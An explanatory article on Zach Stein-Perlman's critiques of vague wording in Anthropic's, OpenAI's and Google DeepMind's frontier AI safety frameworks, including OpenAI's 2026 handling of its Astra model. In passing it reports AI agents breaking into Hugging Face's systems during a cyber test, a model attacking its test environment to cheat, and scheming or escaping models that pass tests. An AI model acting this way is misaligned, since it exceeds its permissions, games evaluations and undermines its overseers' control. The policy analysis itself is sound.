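# Zach Stein-Perlman and AI Lab Watch on the vagueness of frontier AI safety frameworks

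## What are frontier AI safety frameworks, and what did Stein-Perlman ask of them?

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. The companies write these documents themselves, and at first no law required them to. The wording matters because a company can later decide in its own favour anything the document leaves open.

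Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, has examined that wording more closely than most. In *The current state of RSPs*, Stein-Perlman (2024) reduces a framework to a plan for assessing risk and a plan for safety practices that depend on the results. "RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its own framework, but Stein-Perlman uses the term for every company's.

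Anthropic's policy, as of November 2024, is a fair example of how this works. Anthropic committed to testing its models at least every six months for certain abilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The policy also described a capability threshold, the level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model would reach the CBRN threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy such weapons, compared with what they could do with the online resources of 2023. Once tests showed that a model might have reached the threshold, Anthropic had to introduce safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These included protections against misuse by customers and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the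 trained model. Anthropic had to restrict the model's deployment until the misuse protections were ready and pause training until the security was ready.

A promise of this form is called an if-then commitment. Part of its appeal is political. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky pointed out that people can accept such a commitment without agreeing on whether major risks are close. They need only agree that certain situations would call for certain measures if they arose.

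### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape in September 2023 at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, ARC Evals helped Anthropic write the first Responsible Scaling Policy and published its own post on the concept a few days after Anthropic released the policy. Anthropic's announcement, *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning cases where a model directly causes large-scale devastation.

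A summary of ARC Evals' proposal, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, includes questions that a good policy should answer, such as how the developer will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly, and how outsiders can check that it is keeping its word. ARC Evals hoped that adopting such a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" that the developer would notice when going further became too dangerous, and would act on it. Most of the later argument about vagueness is about whether the published texts provide that signal.

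OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The three documents have much in common but use different words for similar things, as *We read every lab’s safety plan so you don’t have to* shows. The last column below lists the abilities that, according to Stein-Perlman, each company was testing for in November 2024.

| Company | Framework | First published | Name for a threshold | Abilities tested |
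|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Capability Threshold | CBRN weapons, AI research, cyberattack |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 (beta) | "High" or "Critical" level | CBRN weapons, cyberattack, persuasion, autonomy |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Critical Capability Level (CCL) | Biology, cyberattack, autonomy, machine-learning research |

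On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's document appeared, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Samsung and xAI, signed the voluntary pledge in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Signers without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This applied to most signers, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

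By the French summit in February 2025, about half the companies had delivered, by Stein-Perlman's count. An updated edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), listed twelve published frameworks that December, by which time four more companies had joined the pledge. It also covered Senate Bill 53, a Californian law under which large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. The law makes precise wording more valuable but also riskier for the company, since a company can hardly breach a clause that requires nothing definite. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

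### What Stein-Perlman asked for

Stein-Perlman launched the website AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, according to *Frontier AI Companies*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong. The launch post described the site as unincorporated, unfunded and the work of one person, though Michael Keenan did most of the web development. The site centred on a scorecard that graded companies on safety, and it came to include a blog and a page that collected the companies' public commitments. By the end of May, Stein-Perlman had also posted about Google DeepMind's framework, the Seoul pledge, the companies' limited use of outside evaluators and the trust that helps to govern Anthropic. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

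The page of commitments came with a short post on 29 May 2024 about what a good commitment looks like. Stein-Perlman wrote that companies should announce their safety measures and show that they are taking them, partly because that puts pressure on other companies to do the same. They should also explain their plans for various situations, but keep those plans distinct from binding promises. Stein-Perlman (2024) had made the same point eleven days earlier in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, writing that a company would ideally make hard commitments and also talk about what it expects to do, "clearly distinguishing between these two kinds of statements." On this view, talking about plans is useful but earns little credit by itself.

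Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to tie their promises to warning signs. People disagree about how dangerous AI is, but a company unsure of the danger can still promise to act if a particular sign appears. One such promise, which no company had made at the time, was to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape.

Some safety measures would do good if every leading developer took them, but would heavily burden a single company and achieve little if it acted alone. Stein-Perlman suggested that a company promise to take such measures if it gets assurance that all its main rivals will too, and explain what would count as assurance. Companies often excuse inaction by saying that acting alone only hands the lead to a less careful developer. A company that sincerely believes this can still say exactly what it would do if its rivals acted too.

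Anthropic later made roughly this distinction. Its 2026 policy separates steps it recommends to the whole industry from steps it will take whatever its competitors do, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Some of the recommendations had been unilateral commitments in the old version. The separation makes the status of each statement clearer, but Anthropic says only that it will "strive to advance" the industry-wide steps, which is weaker than promising to take them once rivals do.

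### The LeCun test

Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, set a stricter test in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal account of what the company would have to get right, which Bowman said did not bind the company. Bowman imagined another developer copying Anthropic's policy, making it binding, and handing it to someone who thinks that worries about the safety of highly capable AI are "mostly bullshit". If Anthropic has written the policy well, outsiders should still feel reassured that this developer will behave safely or, failing that, be confident that any lapse will be highly visible and that the developer will have to answer for it.

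Bowman called this the LeCun Test, evidently after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about such dangers. The test is meant to remove any reliance on goodwill. Bowman compared it to SOC 2, a common cybersecurity standard that probably gives some real protection even to a firm that follows it without expecting an attack.

In the same passage, Bowman defended leaving some things open. He wrote that commitments that are much too vague build less trust and make a poor model for other companies, but that if they are much too detailed too early, the company may misjudge which work is important and tie itself to "needless costly busywork".

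Two months later, in November 2024, Stein-Perlman conceded that nobody knows how to write a framework that passes the test unless the framework is extremely conservative. It is hard to design good tests for a dangerous ability in advance, even when everyone agrees it is dangerous, and hard to work out which safeguards are necessary and which would be enough. So the companies describe their thresholds in general terms rather than tying them to particular test results. Outside evaluators or auditors might help the public notice a company behaving unsafely, but Stein-Perlman had seen no strong version of either.

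I think this concession should change how one reads the rest of the criticism.

A company can say today whether it means "we will" or "we would like to", and which of its safeguards go with which threshold, so it is fair to ask for those details. It would be unfair to blame the company for leaving out what nobody knows.

In February 2025 Stein-Perlman described what frameworks at both extremes would look like. A "maximally lazy RSP" would let a company look responsible without doing anything differently. Its thresholds would be vague or extremely high, and its tests would be poor or unspecified. Its plan for responding to danger would be little more than an assurance that the company will make the model safe, and nobody would check. Stein-Perlman thought the new frameworks published for the French summit were basically like that. In another note from early 2025, Stein-Perlman called all the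 existing frameworks "super weak" and told readers not to expect them to matter.

According to the same February post, a strong framework would set thresholds low enough to trigger a response before a model could enable catastrophic harm. Its tests would be difficult and would cover scheming (a model secretly working against its developers) as well as weapons and hacking. The company would also explain how it will judge whether its safeguards are good enough. For example, it might have skilled testers try to get dangerous help from the protected model, and count the safeguards as adequate only if the testers fail or if success takes so much effort that the model makes doing harm no easier. An outside auditor would review the framework and the tests and comment on them publicly.

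On security, Stein-Perlman asked the company to admit that no AI developer has secured its model weights and that this imposes an unacceptable risk, and to commit to very strong security if all the other developers were willing to adopt it.

A company can meet several of these requests before it knows which safeguards will work, because it can still say how it will test them.

### Four kinds of vagueness

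Stein-Perlman's complaints about wording mostly concern four faults. An invented clause illustrates each one, and Bowman's sceptical manager helps show what the clause would let a company get away with.

The simplest fault is a verb that leaves the company discretion. If a company writes "We aim to test every new model before release," a manager can skip the test and still truthfully say that the company had aimed to do it. Stein-Perlman complained that Google DeepMind's first framework used "aim" a lot and never used "commit". The word "may" can have a similar effect. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, Stein-Perlman called several passages "not very commitment-y", including one stating that its recommended security levels "may be adjusted" as its understanding of the risks changed. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may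 utilize". A company could replace such verbs without any new science, though it would give up some freedom.

An undefined higher level is harder to spot, because a commitment like "Models that pass Level 3 will receive Level 4 protection" can be firmly worded. If nobody has written down what Level 4 involves, the manager can define it when a model passes Level 3, and require little. Anthropic's policy had this gap in November 2024, when the company had not yet set its ASL-4 standards, which Stein-Perlman expected to matter much more than ASL-3. Not knowing what to require is a partly reasonable excuse here, since the missing level concerns models that do not exist yet.

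A company can also describe its safeguards in detail without saying what would trigger them. A framework might contain several pages of sound engineering on security measures from Grade 1 to Grade 5, yet the company could stay at Grade 1 forever without violating it. Google DeepMind's first framework listed levels of security and deployment measures in this way, without committing in advance to which level each dangerous capability would require. The company could have matched levels to capabilities provisionally and revised the matches later.

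Finally, a company may promise to write the rule later, as in "If a model reaches the threshold, we will draw up a response plan." This clause has a trigger and a firm verb but doesn't specify a response, so the manager could satisfy it with a plan to carry on as before. The Seoul pledge worked like this on a larger scale for most of its signers, who were promising to write a framework that did not yet exist. Waiting can be sensible, because a plan written after the tests can draw on their results, but the company would then be writing its rule when the model was finished or nearly finished and it would have the most to lose from a strict one.

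## Did Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks commit them to anything?

Google DeepMind's first framework committed the company to very little. OpenAI made firmer promises from the start, but left itself to judge whether it had kept them. Both companies have since rewritten their frameworks, and in August 2026 OpenAI had to apply one of its strictest clauses to one of its models.

### Google DeepMind's first version

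The framework Google DeepMind (2024) published on 17 May is only six pages long. It describes seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs): two for biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, two for AI research and one for autonomy. A model would reach the autonomy level, for example, if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Early-warning tests would flag a model before it reached that level.

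The company was "aiming" to run these tests every time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power and finds a method that gets three times as much out of each unit, its effective compute has grown sixfold. Sixfold growth is a wide gap between tests compared with OpenAI's framework at the time, which called for testing whenever effective compute more than doubled.

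In *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, Stein-Perlman objected to the verb "aim" but thought better verbs would not have helped much. Google DeepMind could have promised to run its tests on schedule, but nothing else in the document was precise enough to promise. The company listed five levels of security, from ordinary industry practice to a level at which people generally cannot access the model's weights, and four levels of protection for deployed models, but it matched none of them to a CCL. The numbering was also confusing, since a model at "level 1" autonomy did not call for level 1 security. The company said it would "formulate a response plan" once a model passed the early-warning tests.

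This also made the thresholds hard to judge. They felt high to Stein-Perlman, who thought six of the seven described abilities that would be a very big deal in ordinary terms. But a high threshold might be fine if it triggers drastic measures and the company has already taken milder ones, and Google DeepMind had not said what any of its thresholds would trigger.

One sentence in Google DeepMind's framework came closer to a commitment than Stein-Perlman's post suggests. If a model reached the warning stage before suitable safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or "implement additional protocols" such as more precise warning tests, so that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog about AI, read this as a promise to halt. If it was a promise, it was a weak one, because the company could choose more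 testing instead of halting and had not worked out which security was appropriate for which CCL.

### Rohin Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a senior Google DeepMind employee, answered the criticism in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. Stein-Perlman had asked whether "deployment" included the company's own use of a model, which matters because much of the danger may come from AI companies using their models to build more AI. Shah replied that it meant external release unless the document stated otherwise. He also said that the three-month rule covered models already released, and blamed poor wording for the confusion. Stein-Perlman added both answers to the post as updates and welcomed the second.

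Shah pointed out that the second level of deployment protection did include some controls on internal use. Stein-Perlman accepted this but replied that those controls seemed to address people misusing the model, and that the greater worry was a model scheming or escaping while the company used it for research. Shah agreed that the framework covered only misuse, and said the team had started there because misuse seemed likely to appear first.

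Shah explained the missing commitments by writing that the science was at an early stage, so the company preferred to try the framework for a while and fix any problems. It was already testing its models without having promised to, and had published results for Gemini 1.5. Shah was also glad that Google's leaders thought carefully about which commitments they were willing to make. His explanation is a decent reason for leaving the safeguards open, but a poorer one for not promising the tests, which the company already knew how to run.

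### Later versions

In version 2, Google DeepMind (2025) gave each misuse CCL a "recommended" security level. It borrowed the scale from RAND, a research organisation that ranks security by the kind of attacker it should keep out. Models that could significantly help with a mass-casualty weapon or a serious cyberattack would get level 2, those that substantially sped up AI research would get level 3, and those that could automate it entirely would get level 4. The company stressed, though, that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

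Stein-Perlman thought these levels were low, but allowed that the deployment section might be an exception to the "not very commitment-y" wording. It is, because under version 2 a model that has reached a misuse CCL goes on general release "only after" a governance body inside the company finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is an argument, which others can assess, that the company has reduced the risk enough. The requirement is firm, but the company's own reviewers decide what "adequate" means.

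Elsewhere version 2 was looser than version 1. It dropped the sixfold and three-month intervals, and the company now wrote that it "intend[s]" to test its most powerful models "regularly". In version 2, a response plan "may involve" putting work on hold, whereas version 1 used "would" instead of "may".

Google DeepMind released version 3 of its framework in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. This partly met Stein-Perlman's complaint about internal deployment. The new *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) also contained criteria for deciding when a dangerous model's risk is acceptable, but it introduced them with the words "if, for example", so a model could presumably pass on other grounds.

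The latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, from April 2026. The company removed "for example" and raised the recommended security for several CCLs to a new "level 2+", meant to keep out insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but less extreme harm. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model can still meet the security condition without the recommended level if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". One possible ground is that the security matches what other developers give similar models, so if its rivals protect their models badly, Google DeepMind can do the same and stay within its framework.

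| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Aiming to evaluate" at set intervals | "Intend to evaluate" "regularly" | "Conduct" an assessment before a new model's first external release, except for some low-risk releases |
| Security at a CCL | No level matched to any CCL | A recommended level for each misuse CCL, which "may be adjusted" | A recommended level, or whatever the company assesses as adequate |
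| Deployment at a CCL | "Appropriate" safeguards, not matched to any CCL | General release "only after" an internal body approves the safety case | External release, and high-risk internal use at the AI research CCLs, "only after" an internal body accepts the remaining risk |
| Safeguards not ready | "Would put on hold" work, or add protocols | Plan "may involve" a hold | No mention of a hold |

Google DeepMind now ties safeguards to CCLs. Its framework recommends security safeguards but allows exceptions, and it requires a deployment review but sets no fixed standard for passing it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, similarly found that the update is an improvement but that the company still relies on its own judgement and answers to few outsiders.

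### OpenAI's first rules

OpenAI (2023) wrote its beta framework in much firmer language. It scored each model's risk in every category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. Under the rules Stein-Perlman quotes, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. If a model was heading for "critical", OpenAI would "commit to ensuring" that sufficient safeguards were in place by the time the model reached that level.

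The deployment rule depended entirely on the second score, but OpenAI had not explained which safeguards would lower it or how well they had to work. For example, if the model was supposed to refuse dangerous requests, OpenAI had not said how hard it should be to get around the refusals. Stein-Perlman called the rule "barely more specific than" a promise to deploy only if it's safe. In a later post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman explained that the scoring method made this worse because OpenAI planned to run its tests again on the protected model. A model that refuses to answer will do badly on such a test and get a low risk score, even though a user who knows how to jailbreak it (trick it into answering) can still get the dangerous help.

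The rule on development was even harder to understand, because refusals and account bans work on customers and a model in training has none. Stein-Perlman concluded that the rule was "not meaningful, unless I misunderstand".

OpenAI promised that it "will ensure" hardened security by the time a model scored high. It said this "might require" limiting access to named people, running the model only in restricted environments, and giving information security a higher priority. The security team would assess the result, so OpenAI could keep the promise without taking any of these steps if the team was satisfied.

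Stein-Perlman also complained about two gaps in OpenAI's framework. It did not directly cover internal deployment, so OpenAI could itself use a model that it considered too dangerous to sell. It also did not bind Microsoft, although OpenAI seemed to have a legal duty to share its models with Microsoft. OpenAI could have fixed the first gap by adding a paragraph, but fixing the second would have required Microsoft's agreement.

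OpenAI used firm language when it wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its test results, but by November 2024 this seemed not to have happened. The following year, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI had ignored the commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for outside testing only if the company decides that a release warrants it, which Stein-Perlman called "weaker but more honest".

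### Was Stein-Perlman too hard on OpenAI?

In the May 2024 post, Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's framework "promising" and OpenAI's "unpromising". A commenter suspected him of "unfairly rewarding Anthropic for just not engaging with the hardest parts" of the problem. The commenter argued that OpenAI had at least said what it would do about the most dangerous models, even if its thresholds were too high, while Anthropic had not yet written its rules for ASL-4. After reading both documents, the commenter had a better idea of OpenAI's plans than of Anthropic's.

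Stein-Perlman disagreed, calling Anthropic's ASL-3 rules reasonable and OpenAI's thresholds and commitments unreasonable. Stein-Perlman also said that Anthropic treated internal deployment like external deployment, while OpenAI offered almost no protection for internal deployment. Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic's framework would be at least as bad as OpenAI's if the ASL-4 rules turned out to be meaningless, but said that Anthropic knew about this gap and admitted it. This admission, Stein-Perlman added, mattered more for predicting what a company would do than for judging what it had promised so far.

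That last remark supports much of the commenter's point. As a commitment about extremely dangerous models, a flawed rule is better than none, and Stein-Perlman preferred Anthropic partly because he trusted it to write a good one later. The complaint about internal deployment still holds, because Anthropic had a rule for it and OpenAI did not. The commenter agreed that this was a good sign for Anthropic, though OpenAI did at least allow internal use of high-risk models but not critical ones.

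Mowshowitz also took a milder view of OpenAI's document, calling it concrete and saying it would be pretty good if the company followed its spirit, though its highest thresholds were too high. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would follow it, because the company had broken other public promises, and considered that and Microsoft's access bigger problems than the text. Mowshowitz agreed with Stein-Perlman that Google DeepMind's framework was weak and unambitious.

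### The 2025 rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta framework with one that dropped the post-safeguard scores and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice.

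In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI was now thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and had finally taken up the danger of a misaligned model inside the company, which the old version covered in one sentence. But "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right standard for any dangerous ability, so it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be. The company listed several kinds of evidence that might show a model to be safe, including its behaviour in tests, without saying which would be enough. A scheming model could behave well in every test and still cause a catastrophe later. Stein-Perlman wrote that the document therefore "isn't much of a commitment", and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

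Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber risk sounded "extremely high", although OpenAI had lowered it in 2025. Under the 2023 version, a model met the threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. It is hard to imagine any model doing that. Under the 2025 version, a model need only do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model also meets the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

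### GPT-6 Astra

Sixteen months later OpenAI had a model that reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

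For a Critical cyber model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards fit for that level. The framework contained no such standards, so on a strict reading OpenAI had to stop work on Astra until it had written some. But the clause requires OpenAI only to specify the standards, not to publish them, and the company could do that quickly and carry on. It is also unclear whether a strong suspicion that a model is Critical triggers the halt or only a formal rating does, although the framework separately requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will become Critical.

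OpenAI's actions fit the looser reading. On 7 August it introduced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments and limits on network access, and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused while others continued. The company was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements.

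Of these measures, monitoring alone added roughly a fifth to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI had also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, but that is hard to attribute to the framework. OpenAI says the pause followed an incident in which its AI agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The stricter controls of 7 August are easier to attribute to the framework, because OpenAI presented them as its response to the possible Critical rating.

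OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It had judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase Stein-Perlman had found empty. The evidence was more informative than that phrase. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop a suspicious task, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But the framework has no figure for judging whether a 91.5% refusal rate is high enough, even with the other protections, so OpenAI could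 have released the model at 80% and used the same words.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, OpenAI still said that it "will evolve" the document, and two weeks later it rated the model by the 2025 definition. OpenAI broke no promise by being late, because it had only said that it expected to make the update.

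## What did Anthropic's policy leave undefined or open to discretion?

Stein-Perlman rated Anthropic's policy above its rivals', but Anthropic had put off writing the rules for its most dangerous models. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it replaced many specific requirements with general ones, and in a second rewrite in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause.

### The promise to define ASL-4

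The 2023 policy set rules only up to ASL-3, but Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", as the journalist Garrison Lovely recounted in the newsletter Obsolete (2025). Before training an ASL-3 model, the company had to describe the abilities that would call for ASL-4, along with early-warning tests called "warning sign evaluations".

In an early online debate, a defender of the policy called this promise an "IOU" and saw nothing wrong with that. The defender argued that a company can only plan so far ahead, so it should set its rules in stages rather than stop until it can plan the whole way. They hoped that before the IOU came due, an independent body would write standards that Anthropic could adopt.

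A critic replied that Anthropic could too easily meet its commitment to define ASL-4. Anthropic had not said how strict the definition would be, so it could write a blog post about ASL-4 and carry on. The critic thought it misleading to call this a concrete condition for pausing. The critic also objected that Anthropic could keep building larger models until tests showed danger, and thought it should have to show safety first. The defender mostly agreed with this second objection, but worried that building the models might be the only way to get evidence of safety.

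The promise had a deadline, so outsiders could at least tell whether Anthropic met it, but they had no agreed way to judge whether the eventual definition was good.

### "Routinely"

Anthropic's first review of its compliance found some small lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic concluded in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it needed better tracking and "more flexibility".

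The old policy required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic said the three-month rule had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. Under the new policy, the company would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown fourfold since its last comprehensive assessment, and if so, it would do another.

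In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), Stein-Perlman objected to the policy's use of the word "routinely", and he gave an example in the comments. If Anthropic makes its routine check every two months, one check could fall 5.5 months after the last comprehensive assessment. Anthropic would not need to do another assessment then, because six months would not have passed. The requirement would apply only at the next check, at 7.5 months, so Anthropic could go well over six months between assessments without breaking its policy. The compute rule has the same problem, since effective compute could grow 3.9-fold by one check and far more than fourfold by the next.

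Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had helped with the rewrite, found the complaint contradictory. He read the policy as already requiring an assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought that Anthropic had wanted to set when an assessment starts, because nobody knows in advance how long one will take, and that it had left the gap by accident in drafting.

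Stein-Perlman agreed that Anthropic surely meant six months at most, and mainly objected that such wording made it harder to say "Anthropic has clearly committed to X" when comparing companies. The objection is modest, but nobody in the exchange gave a reason to keep the word. Anthropic could have promised to start an assessment within six months of the last one, which would have allowed for assessments of unknown length.

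### Who decides, and when the rules can loosen

The rewrite also made the safeguards for dangerous models more abstract. To deploy one, Anthropic now had to make a case that its protections were good enough, whereas the old policy had listed more of them. Stein-Perlman accepted this but said it made the procedure for judging the case "super important". That procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, was taking over as Responsible Scaling Officer.

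One commenter asked why Anthropic had not given the decision to its board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable. The board did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust. The commenter also suggested giving the officer a three-year contract that the company could not renew or end early.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its rules. If another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2023 policy had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state whose AI development was leading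 to catastrophe, and Anthropic could use it only in consultation with governments.

Stein-Perlman thought the idea behind the footnote was fine but wanted Anthropic to distinguish between staying behind a reckless leader, which adds little risk, and trying to beat the leader, in which case Anthropic might reasonably add a lot of risk itself if that lowers the total. Stein-Perlman also wanted a much louder warning, such as an estimate of how many people Anthropic's own models could be expected to kill each year.

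Some of the new wording had weaknesses similar to those in Google DeepMind's framework. Under the 2023 policy, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own were grounds for ASL-3. The new policy turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", by which Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic would specify the required safeguards once a model reached the checkpoint. Apart from a brief note that autonomous replication might deserve attention, the policy did not address scheming or models escaping.

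### The criticisms Stein-Perlman withdrew

Stein-Perlman had also accused Anthropic of misdescribing that old autonomy threshold. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50% of "the tasks" listed in an appendix. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it called a 50% score on five such tasks a "yellow line". That sounded like only a warning, and Stein-Perlman thought the company had quietly softened the threshold.

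Hubinger replied that "yellow line" was just Anthropic's name for the score at which it could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Another commenter then found in the appendix that Anthropic had offered the five tasks only as examples and placeholders. The actual threshold was 50% on a wider range of tasks of similar difficulty, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, though the five tasks may have been a poor warning test. Stein-Perlman wrote "Mea culpa" and corrected the claim wherever it had appeared in public. His mistake is still some evidence that the old wording was unclear, since he had read these documents closely and misunderstood where the threshold was.

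The other change of mind, about security, matters more for the argument about vagueness. The 2023 ASL-3 standard listed specific measures, such as keeping model weights in central storage, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions, and sweeping the premises for intruders. Anthropic had also promised a fuller list once RAND published a report on securing weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, but the fuller list never appeared.

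Under the 2024 standard, Anthropic instead had to show that it was "highly protected" against most attackers. It listed the groups it meant to keep out, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, and the groups it did not aim to stop, such as state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its staff on security-related work, and about 8% were already doing it, so the company could stay within that range without hiring anyone.

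Stein-Perlman at first called the new standard "too vague for me to feel good about" and very far from passing the LeCun test. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that it was more precise on the most important points, which were the attackers the company must resist and how it must check that it can resist them. He agreed that it would fail the test, because the guidance on audits was too loose.

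This persuaded Stein-Perlman, who added to the original comment that nobody knows which protections will be best and that "tying hands to implement specific mitigations would waste resources". Stein-Perlman wrote that companies should make more abstract commitments about what their safeguards must achieve, but that the strong versions of such commitments "require external auditing". A company that promises only a result, and also judges whether it has achieved it, keeps most of its discretion.

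### Could anyone have audited Anthropic?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic replied that he knew of no outside organisation able to do such an audit. He called third-party auditing "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition", and pointed out that Anthropic had promised to seek expert feedback and was funding new evaluators.

He cited a post in which METR said that it did not oversee the AI companies. Another commenter objected that METR had written in the same post that it was keen to try auditing, and that poor access and confidentiality agreements had held it back. Anthropic could fix both by sharing models before release and letting METR publish what it found.

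A METR staff member then partly supported each side, saying that METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice. But the staff member said the companies' limited willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle, and that it would be "pretty misleading" to conclude that nobody could do anything useful. METR could review a proposed policy, go through a checklist of good testing practice, or place an employee inside a company to watch how it worked. If a company had a formal arrangement and METR lacked the staff to run a test, METR would expect to say publicly that the gap was METR's fault.

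Hatfield-Dodds was therefore right that Anthropic could not simply buy a full audit in 2024. His argument that this was a reason to promise so little was weaker, because Anthropic could have committed to giving METR access and let it do what it could.

### Had Anthropic defined ASL-4 by the time it needed to?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first model to get those protections. The 2023 promise now seemed due, but Lovely alleged in Obsolete that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4.

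A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the 2024 rewrite had changed the levels to refer to sets of safeguards rather than types of model. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Hubinger wrote "This is false" of the claim that ASL-4 was undefined. The policy named two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both and found that it reached neither.

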